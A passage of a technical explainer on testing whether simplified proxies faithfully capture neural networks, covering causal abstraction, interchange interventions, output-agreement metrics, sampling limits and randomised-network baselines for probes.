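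The graph and the query determine whether observations are enough to identify the right answer. Xia and colleagues test this by training two NCMs that respect the graph and match the observed distribution, one to maximize the queried probability and the other to minimize it. If the two values are equal, every proxy that fits the graph and the data must give that answer, and if they differ, the graph and the data do not settle the query. With perfect training and unlimited data, the test is always correct, but in practice, a small difference between the values has to be treated as equality.

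In the simplest favourable case, each endogenous variable has its own exogenous variable, independent of all the others. A known graph then settles every interventional query, provided that every combination of values has positive probability. The formula is

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(v_i | pa_i), over all variables V_i outside X,

for values v that agree with the intervention. One keeps the observed conditional distribution of each variable given its parents and leaves out the factors for the variables that the intervention overwrites.

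The XOR network violates the proviso about positive probability, called positivity. The network and the rival with H1 XOR H2 have the same graph. The formula for the effect of forcing H1 to 1 requires the probability of Y given H1 = 1 and H2 = 0, but that combination never occurs in ordinary runs. Emadi notes that a known graph may not be enough to answer interventional queries when positivity does not hold.

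Positivity fails in every deterministic network whose SCM includes more than one layer. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so any pair of activations that violates this function has probability zero. Suppose a researcher trains a replacement for one layer on the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Even if the replacement has the right inputs and outputs, the training data do not determine how it responds to activations that only an intervention can produce. She could fix this by also training on altered activations, but those are interventional (level-2) data.

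Even a correct graph and positivity do not secure agreement at level 3. Two members of Ibeling and Icard's family, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, have the same arrow from X to Y but differ in how often Y would have changed.

### How much information is missing

Emadi measures the gap between levels with the *description gap*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs all the higher-level answers when given the lower-level answers and the number of variables, n. If the gap were zero, up to a constant, a short general-purpose program could compute the higher-level answers from these inputs.

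One of Emadi's constructions shows the gap between levels 1 and 2. It has n = 2m + 1 variables, consisting of a root that is a fair coin and two groups of m variables. Each variable in the first group copies the root. Each variable in the second group is the AND of the root and a selection of variables from the first group. On ordinary runs, the variables are either all 0 or all 1, whatever the selections are. If we force one variable in the first group to 0, the variables in the second group that read it are always 0, while the others remain fair coins.

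Each of the m² possible connections is either present or absent, so 2^(m²) different systems look identical at level 1. With m = 10, the system has 21 variables and about 100 bits are missing, up to a constant. The number of missing bits grows with the square of the number of variables, and they are still needed if we accept slightly wrong answers, as long as every probability is off by less than 1/4. If the connections are random, a learner who sees only ordinary runs has at most one chance in 2^(m²) of getting all the interventional answers right, however many runs she sees. Experiments supply the missing information quickly, because forcing each of the m variables in the first group to 0 in turn reveals every connection.

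The gap between levels 2 and 3 is harder to close. Emadi takes m independent copies of the coin pair, each following either Y = U or Y = X XOR U. Every intervention gives the same distribution whichever rule each copy follows, so someone who knows the result of every possible intervention is still missing m bits. In a variant where each Y may depend on several of the X variables, the number of missing bits again grows with the square of n.

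Emadi designed these systems to make the gap large, so the figures are not estimates for trained networks. They do show that a proxy can fit ordinary behaviour perfectly and still need a large correction to handle interventions. In the construction with two groups, the missing information is the causal graph, and someone who already had the graph would need only a constant number of extra bits.

### When level 3 can be recovered

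Chen and Du look for assumptions under which lower-level information settles every counterfactual query. They begin with a relation between SCMs that they call *exogenous isomorphism*. Two SCMs over the same endogenous variables, with a shared causal order, are exogenously isomorphic if one can translate the exogenous variables of one into those of the other so that

- the translation is one-to-one and works separately for each variable;
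- it turns the first exogenous distribution into the second;
- each function gives the same result as its counterpart when it receives the translated value.

The earlier SCMs Y = U and Y = 1 − U meet these conditions, with 1 − U as the translation. Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic SCMs are always level-3 consistent. A proxy therefore needs only an equivalent relabelling of the true exogenous variables to answer every counterfactual query correctly.

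Chen and Du then prove that four assumptions together determine an SCM with real-valued variables up to such a relabelling. First, the exogenous variables are independent, with one for each endogenous variable. Second, the causal order is known. Third, the observational distribution is known and has a strictly positive density. Fourth, when each endogenous variable is a single number, it either strictly increases with its exogenous variable for all values of its parents or strictly decreases with it for all of them. They extend this fourth condition to vectors and use it to design neural SCMs that learn from observational data.

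An example shows why the last assumption is needed. Suppose U is normally distributed around 0, and that Y = U when X = 0 and Y = 10 + 2U when X = 1. If a run has X = 0 and Y = 1, then U = 1, and Y would have been 12 had X been 1. Suppose instead that Y = 10 − 2U when X = 1. Because U is symmetric around 0, the distribution of Y for each value of X is the same as before, but in the same run Y would have been 8 had X been 1. The assumption excludes this second model because Y increases with U when X = 0 and decreases with U when X = 1. If the direction is the same for both values of X, each run keeps its rank, so a run with Y at the 80th percentile among those with X = 0 would also have been at the 80th percentile had X been 1.

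The rule Y = X XOR U switches direction in the same way, since Y rises with U when X = 0 and falls with U when X = 1. Chen and Du's theorem does not apply to coins, but the example shows why data cannot establish the assumption about direction, because no experiment on X and Y can distinguish this rule, which violates the assumption, from Y = U, which satisfies it.

An ordinary neural network does not satisfy Chen and Du's assumptions. A layer's activations depend only on the activations before it, so the layer has no exogenous variable of its own for them to increase or decrease with. The assumptions are better suited to learning an SCM from noisy measurements of a patient or an economy, which, unlike a network, cannot be rerun with the same noise.

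## Comparing a model with a proxy that has different variables

The XOR network and its rival with the rule H1 XOR H2 have the same variables, so any question we can ask about one we can also ask about the other. Most proxies have fewer variables than their targets. If a proxy has no variable H1, forcing H1 to 1 is not defined in the proxy. Agreement between the model and the proxy is undefined until we specify an *alignment map*, which matches the model's states and interventions to the proxy's.

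Suppose a researcher suspects that the XOR network works by counting. Her proxy has a single intermediate variable, C = A + B, and outputs 1 if C is 1 and 0 otherwise. In the network, H1 + H2 equals A + B on every input, so she proposes that C corresponds to H1 + H2. With this translation, the proxy has the right intermediate value and the right output on all four inputs. She also has to translate interventions to find out whether the proxy responds to them correctly.

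### The commuting condition

An alignment map has two parts, which the literature usually calls τ and ω. The function τ turns a complete state of the model into a state of the proxy, and ω turns an intervention on the model into an intervention on the proxy. Let M_i(u) be the state that the model reaches on input u under the intervention i, and let M′ be the proxy. The proxy is an exact abstraction of the model, relative to an agreed set of interventions, if

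τ(M_i(u)) = M′_{ω(i)}(u)

for every input u and every i in the set. Intervening on the model and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the proxy. Mathematicians say that two operations *commute* when their order makes no difference.

The counting proxy passes some of these tests and fails others. If we force both H1 and H2 to 1 on input (0,0), the network outputs 0, and the translated state is C = 2, Y = 0. The corresponding intervention on the proxy, do(C = 2), also gives Y = 0. If we force H1 to 1 and H2 to 0, the translated state is C = 1, Y = 0, but do(C = 1) in the proxy gives Y = 1. Forcing only H1 to 1 has no counterpart in the proxy, because C could be either 1 or 2, depending on H2.

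Of the four ways to set both hidden units, only H1 = 1, H2 = 0 causes a failure. If the researcher leaves this setting out of the agreed set of interventions because no input produces it, the counting proxy is an exact abstraction. Someone who claims that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs to specify both the interventions and the translation under which the claim holds.

Geiger and colleagues credit this kind of exact transformation to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues. Beckers and Halpern developed the idea in 2019, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates their definitions for neural networks. In this version, τ determines ω. An intervention on the network corresponds to one on the proxy if τ translates the network states compatible with the first into exactly the proxy states compatible with the second. This rule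 excludes forcing H1 alone in the counting example. An abstraction is *strong* if every possible intervention on the proxy has a counterpart in the network, and *constructive* if each proxy variable also has its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups.

The requirement of separate groups fits neural networks poorly, because a concept is often spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. Forcing a neuron to a value disturbs all of these concepts. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to a broader class of interventions, which can modify a component's existing function instead of replacing it. They identify when such changes behave like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables. A researcher can then describe the activations in new coordinates and match groups of those coordinates to the proxy's variables.

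For example, we can describe the XOR network's hidden layer by S = H1 + H2 and D = H2 − H1. These two numbers carry the same information as H1 and H2, but each depends on both units. On input (0,0), S and D are both 0. To change D to 1 while leaving S at 0, we have to set H1 to −1/2 and H2 to 1/2, values that neither unit produces without an intervention. The output unit outputs 1 when D is at least 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In these coordinates, D alone determines the output.

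### The invariance condition

The counting proxy fails because it gives two different states the same value. The states (H1, H2) = (0,1) and (1,0) both translate to C = 1, but the network outputs 1 in the first and 0 in the second. No other output rule for C would help, since any rule gives only one output for C = 1.

Xia and Bareinboim describe how to build a translation that avoids this. Their example is a nutrition study that records the restaurant, the dish, the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in it, and the customer's body mass index (BMI). They drop the restaurant, combine the three nutrients into one variable, calories, and give the same value to all meals for which

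Z = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

comes out the same. A meal with 25 g of carbohydrate and no other nutrients has 100 kcal, and so does one with 25 g of protein. If the two meals affect BMI in the same way, nothing is lost by treating them alike. If they don't, the question of what a 100 kcal meal does to BMI has two answers, and no proxy built on calories can give both.

Xia and Bareinboim call the requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. Two low-level states may share a high-level value only if, for every setting of the exogenous variables, they lead to the same high-level values of everything downstream. They prove that, for a given translation, a proxy that matches the model at all three levels exists if and only if the model, or some SCM that is level-3 consistent with it, satisfies this condition. When the model itself satisfies it, they construct the proxy by taking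 any low-level state that fits the high-level values, applying the model's functions and translating the result.

Their example of a failure is cholesterol. In a simplified model, heart disease usually occurs when LDL cholesterol is high and HDL is low, and usually doesn't occur otherwise. A data scientist adds the two together as "total cholesterol". Setting a patient's total to 1 can then mean setting LDL high and HDL low, which gives a 90% risk of disease, or the reverse, which gives 10%. Apart from the noise, the disease rule is the output rule of the XOR network, with LDL in place of H2 and HDL in place of H1. Using the difference works in both cases, because LDL − HDL and D = H2 − H1 both satisfy the invariance condition.

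A bad translation is easier to notice in the patients than in the network. Both ways of reaching a total of 1 occur among ordinary patients, so doctors might notice that studies of total cholesterol give conflicting results. But the counting proxy would look perfect no matter how long we watched the network run on ordinary inputs.

Many useful simplifications discard details that affect later variables. A later paper, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025), lets a high-level value stand for a probability distribution over the low-level values it covers. In its example, two insurers offer the same two cheap plans in different proportions. One plan leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous until we say how often it means each plan. If we use each insurer's proportions,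 a customer with a cheap plan has a 74% chance of approval at the first insurer and 26% at the second. The proxy now gives definite answers, but these are averages that would change if the insurers changed their mix of plans.

### Agreement level by level

With a translation in place, the definition of level-i consistency carries over to systems with different variables. For an interventional question, Xia and Bareinboim require that

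Σ P_model(Y = y | do(x)) = P_proxy(Y′ = y′ | do(x′)),

where x translates to x′ and the sum runs over all low-level values y that translate to y′. The same pattern applies to observational and counterfactual questions. A proxy is *level-i τ-consistent* with the model if the equality holds for every level-i question that has a translation. Some questions have none. A proxy that knows only calories has no counterpart to the probability that a dish contains 5 g of carbohydrate.

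A proxy can be consistent at only one level even when its translation allows consistency at all three. Xia and Bareinboim describe a drug that patients take in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only them. The proxy drops wealth and has one treatment variable, which is 1 if the patient takes both doses and 0 otherwise. Among patients who choose to take both doses, 85% recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50% would. One proxy with these variables has a recovery rate of 85% in both cases, so it is consistent at level 1 but not at level 2. Their construction procedure produces another proxy, with the same variables and translation, that is consistent at all three levels. This proxy keeps the influence of wealth as an exogenous variable that affects both treatment and recovery.

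They also prove an abstract version of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Even with simplified variables, a proxy that is τ-consistent at one level is almost never τ-consistent at a higher one without further assumptions. The invariance condition guarantees that a fully consistent proxy exists, but it does not identify which of the proxies that fit the ordinary data is the consistent one.

### Interchange interventions and their score

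A large network has far too many possible interventions to test them all, and most would set activations to values of no interest. Researchers therefore often use *interchange interventions*. One runs the network on a *base* input, but gives a chosen component the value it takes on a different input, the *source*. One then does the same with the corresponding variable in the proxy and compares the outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of tests in which the outputs match:

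IIA = (number of base and source pairs with matching outputs) / (number of pairs tested).

We can compute this in full for the rival to the XOR network. The alignment map matches each hidden unit to the unit of the same name, and we swap H1. The four possible bases and four possible sources give 16 pairs. H1 is 1 on the source (1,1) and 0 on the other three.

| Base | H2 in the base | Network, H1 = 0 from source | Rival, H1 = 0 from source | Network, H1 = 1 from source | Rival, H1 = 1 from source |
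|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs differ for only one pair, base (0,0) and source (1,1), so the rival scores 15/16, or about 94%. This pair produces H1 = 1, H2 = 0, the only state in which the two rules differ. The network is deterministic and the failure is systematic, though a researcher could easily mistake the missing 6% for noise.

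The score also looks better than it should because many of the tests are too easy. In ten of the 16 pairs, H1 has the same value in the base and the source, so the swap changes nothing and any proxy that is right on ordinary inputs passes. The rival is right on five of the remaining six pairs. The lookup table, whose hidden units have no effect on its output, scores 11/16 on all pairs but only 1/6 on the pairs in which H1 changes. Reporting accuracy on those six pairs separately would make the difference between the rival and the lookup table much clearer.

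The rival's score also depends on how often each input is drawn and which components are swapped. If (0,0) and (1,1) each made up 1% of inputs and the researcher drew bases and sources independently, the failing pair would come up once in 10,000 tests, and the rival would score 99.99%. If the researcher swapped both hidden units together from the same source, the result would be the source's output, so the rival would score 16/16.

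Geiger and colleagues use the score to measure *approximate* abstraction, where the two sides of the commuting condition match only to some degree. Trained networks rarely match a short algorithm perfectly, so in practice the standard has to be approximate. But because the score is an average, it does not distinguish a proxy that is slightly unreliable everywhere from one that is exact on most inputs and completely wrong on a few. The rival is the second kind. For swaps of H1, it is exact on the bases (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and fails only on (0,0). One response is to combine proxies, using each only on the inputs where it works. If we used the rival on those three bases and a constant output of 0 on (0,0), the combination would score 16/16 on swaps of H1. It would also be less of an explanation, because we would need another rule for choosing which proxy to use on each input.

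### What an unrestricted alignment map permits

In the XOR example, we knew which hidden unit corresponded to which. Researchers studying a trained network usually have to search for the correspondence. A common method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns a change of coordinates for a layer's activations and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To test a variable's assignment, researchers convert the base and source activations to the new coordinates, replace the base's values for that variable's coordinates with the source's, convert the result back to activations and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the change of coordinates so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict the change of coordinates to a rotation or another orthogonal map, which fits the *linear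 representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store concepts in linear subspaces of their activations.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it, and they prove that any algorithm for a task is then an exact abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with texts or digital images;
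- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- from every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The result covers swaps whose new values come from actual inputs, including inputs run with earlier swaps in place. Researchers typically use interventions of this kind.

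The proof builds the algorithm into the map. Because the activations still identify the input, one can choose new coordinates so that each coordinate alone identifies the complete state of the layer. Each coordinate then determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. Swapping one of these coordinates between two different states produces a combination that no unswapped run could produce, since its coordinates now identify different states. The conversion back to ordinary activations can therefore be defined freely for these combinations. Sutter and colleagues pair each combination with an unused activation vector from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires. Enough such vectors exist because there are only countably many combinations and uncountably many vectors that lead to each output.

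The result depends heavily on the condition that activations identify the input, which the XOR network violates. Its hidden layer is in the same state on inputs (0,1) and (1,0), so no map of that layer could recover G1 = A AND NOT B, a hidden unit in the alternative XOR proxy. But if the hidden activations were real numbers that differed even slightly between the two inputs, an unrestricted map could use that difference to recover G1, even if nothing later in the network used it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct in every layer, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third of the five conditions is more doubtful for language models, because some may be unable to produce certain words as their top choice, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

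### Experiments with trained and random networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used orthogonal maps, and the most complex used reversible neural networks, which can represent non-linear changes of coordinates and undo them exactly.

Their main test used a version of the earlier task with two pairs of objects and the same algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results. A small three-layer network solved the task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended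 on the kind of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object to an intermediate variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps, since further experiments suggested that the network's activations did encode the first object.

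They also used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The two smaller models had lower alignment scores when fully trained than with random weights.

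The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these results include a network with random weights, which has not learned to track the order of the names. Its activations still carry enough information about the sentence for the map to compute the order, and changing them changes the output, so the map can find changes that produce the required name. A high IIA in this case is evidence about what the map can do.

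### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, and the Pythia results give some support for this. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, but the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The linear map's IIA is therefore more likely to reflect what the model has learned.

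However, restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that some networks store some concepts non-linearly. A researcher who uses only linear maps could therefore miss a real mechanism, and it would be circular for her to cite their success as evidence that networks store information linearly. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues call the problem of trading a map's accuracy against its complexity the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They offer no general rule for resolving it and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who train probes had the same argument some years earlier, and never settled whether a powerful probe finds information that the network uses or learns the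 task itself.

Testing the map on new kinds of input is more promising. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences, but their IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. So the maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the order of names from the activations. Applying the same search to a network with random weights is another useful control. If the map found in the random network does as well as the one found in the trained network, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

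The theorem also matters less when the researcher fixes the correspondence before testing it. If we decide in advance that H1 in the rival corresponds to H1 in the network, the rival fails on base (0,0) and source (1,1), and we can't change the map to make it pass. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how wide a range of maps was searched and whether the chosen map still worked on inputs unlike those used to find it.

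## Measuring agreement on ordinary inputs

A researcher measures agreement at level 1 by running the network and the proxy on the same ordinary inputs and comparing the results. A circuit or replacement model already contains ablated or substituted parts, but the comparison is still observational if she changes nothing else in either system.

A researcher can compare the network and its proxy on outputs alone, or on both outputs and internal activations. Level-1 consistency requires agreement on both. The XOR proxy with hidden units G1 and G2 matches only the network's outputs, so it is not level-1 consistent with the network. Comparing activations requires an alignment map, which is usually unnecessary for comparing outputs.

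A researcher also has to compare the network and its proxy input by input. A proxy that always gave the opposite answer to the XOR network would output 1 on half of all inputs, just as the network does. The two would have the same overall distribution of outputs but would never agree on any input.

### Measures of output agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of inputs on which the network and its proxy give the highest probability to the same output. Comparing their accuracy is a much weaker test, since two systems that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them.

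Other measures use the full output probabilities. Let p be the network's distribution over outputs on some input, and q the proxy's. The *total variation distance* is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of outputs. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. If the network gives two possible outputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the proxy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. The table compares this case with two others.

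| Network | Proxy | Same top answer? | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) | yes | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | no | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.999999, 0.000001) | yes | 0.001 | 0.006 |

Comparing only the top answers misses the large difference in confidence in the first row and counts the near-tie in the second as a complete failure. In the third row, all three measures show close agreement, even though the proxy underestimates the second output's probability by a factor of 1,000. If that output is a harmful answer, this may be the most important error.

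KL divergence also depends on the order of the two systems. Swapping them in the first row lowers it from 0.31 to 0.23. If the proxy gives probability 0 to any output that the network can produce, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite.

Researchers who test sparse autoencoders often report *loss recovered*. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the network's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next word). They then compare the increase with the one that results from replacing the activations with zeros:

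loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 13.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is 95%, even though the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word has fallen by 39%. The score is high because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. Loss recovered also doesn't measure whether the two systems make the same mistakes, so a proxy could score 100% and still give different wrong answers from the network.

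Circuit scores are often scaled so that the full network scores 100% and an empty circuit, with everything ablated, scores 0%. This scale becomes unreliable when the empty circuit does about as well as the network, because the score is divided by the difference between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task about coloured boxes, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. The divisor was so close to zero that two estimates of the same circuit's score could differ by roughly 122 percentage points just because they used different test examples. This noise is worth estimating before concluding that a circuit found on one version of a task fails on another.

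### Agreement on activations

The usual measure for activations is *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether high explained variance means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 known directions, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

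When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth recovered 99.9%. A proxy can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features. Missing a rare feature also barely lowers its score, because the score is an average over activations and most of them don't contain that feature.

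### What a sample can establish

All these scores depend on which inputs the researcher samples. For example, a proxy that computes A OR B matches the XOR network on every input except (1,1). It scores 75% if the four inputs are equally common and 99% if (1,1) makes up 1% of the sample. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the rate of disagreement in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. But if some inputs that come up in use never came up in testing, the test puts no limit on the rate.

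Even when inputs are sampled from the right distribution, finding no disagreement only puts an upper limit on how often the systems disagree. If they disagree on a fraction r of inputs, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − r)^n. For n = 3,000 and r = 0.1%, this is about 5%. A researcher who finds no disagreement in 3,000 samples can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would require about three million samples with no disagreement.

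In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a proxy that disagreed with the network on 0.1% of them would disagree a million times.

The 0.1% limit also assumes that the samples are independent and that the researcher chose the proxy before seeing them. Three thousand prompts written from 30 templates may carry little more information than 30 independent prompts. If she tried 1,000 proxies on the same samples and kept one that never disagreed with the network, the limit would rise to about 0.33%, because trying more proxies makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck.

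Like interchange intervention accuracy, a mean KL divergence does not distinguish small errors everywhere from large errors on a few inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) measured the KL divergence between a language model and circuits for three tasks on a million random pairs, each made up of a prompt and a corrupted version of it. Each circuit's highest KL divergence was far above its mean, though the gap was smaller for a circuit that completes a date range with a later year. Reporting the maximum and high percentiles reveals such failures, but even a million random samples may miss the worst input.

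Jones and colleagues try to predict extreme cases in a large set of queries from a smaller sample. They estimate the probability that each sampled query produces some unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A researcher could try the same with the total variation distance between a network and its proxy, since it also gives a graded value for each input. However, Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are sampled, and that a small sample may miss the extreme cases.

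### Long generated outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small differences accumulate. If a network and its proxy have the same top answer for 99.9% of tokens, and the exceptions are independent, they will agree throughout a 500-token text only about 61% of the time. After the first difference, they are also continuing different texts.

The KL divergence between distributions over whole texts is a sum over infinitely many possible texts, so in general nobody can compute it exactly. The standard estimate averages ln(p/q) over texts sampled from the network, where p and q are the probabilities that the network and the proxy assign to each text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is correct in expectation but very noisy, and can even be negative, although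 the true divergence never is.

In the earlier example with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), each sample of the first output contributes ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 to the estimate, and each sample of the second contributes ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. With three samples, there is a 22% chance that all are the first output, which makes the estimate −0.41 instead of the correct 0.31.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text, then adding up the results. In the two-output example, this gives 0.31 every time. For longer texts, the estimate still varies with the sampled text, but they prove that its variance is never higher than the standard method's. The variance was substantially lower when they compared a small language model before and after training it to write positive film reviews.

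### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test a proxy on the same kind of data they built it from. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the data change. They trained small transformers to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. This task requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

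They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier positions an attention head reads. One method kept only the directions in which these vectors vary most. With just four directions, the proxy made nearly the same predictions as the network on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the network remained almost perfect but the proxy often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the proxy would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

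Another simplification made the head read only the position with the highest score. This proxy was accurate on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training. The network's accuracy on the deeper strings was about 75%, and the proxy's was slightly higher, so the proxy would have hidden some of the network's failures.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The gaps were greatest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest that other clues in human-written code help to predict the brackets, so simplifying one head matters less.

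These simplifications keep whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what the network needs on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example with a network trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better. A test set that required only the easy feature would have shown no problem with the two-direction version.

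Newer kinds of proxy have related problems. Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a small network's activations became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from the original distribution. A version that adapted to the shift stayed close to the network throughout. This supports Friedman and colleagues' suggestion that fitting proxies to a wider range of data would close some of the gaps.

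Faithfulness scores can even rank candidate circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing known reference circuits, to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score also does better on held-out data. In one set of comparisons on the task of naming a later year, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the ablated parts received values from other inputs. When they received zeros, the figure was 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the pairs that zeroing ranked wrongly, the higher-scoring circuit did about 26 percentage points worse on average. One likely reason is that zeros put the rest of the network in conditions that don't normally occur.

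A proxy can score well on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones without contradiction, because changing the input distribution changes the SCM. The failure is still evidence against mechanistic faithfulness, since a proxy that followed the same steps as the network would normally keep matching it on new inputs. Success on unfamiliar inputs is weaker evidence for faithfulness, since a proxy can match every output and still take different steps.

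### Randomised networks as a null hypothesis

A probe can be seen as a very small proxy, and researchers often compare its accuracy with random guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this comparison can mislead. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

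The position paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, but about one test in 20 would reach that level even if there were no relation. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

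A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen, which is harder to explain as a statistical accident. Words such as "awful" are informative about sentiment, and random layers scramble the information about which words are present without destroying it. The probe can learn to use that information even though the network has learned nothing.

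A better comparison is therefore with the same kind of network with random weights. The null hypothesis is that the probe's score on the trained network is no better than it would be on a randomised one. To test it, a researcher randomises the network B times, trains a new probe each time and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

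With B = 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

The paper applies this test with 100 randomised networks to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. The later layers did show a rising trend.
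- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.
- **Location.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings, which represent words before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

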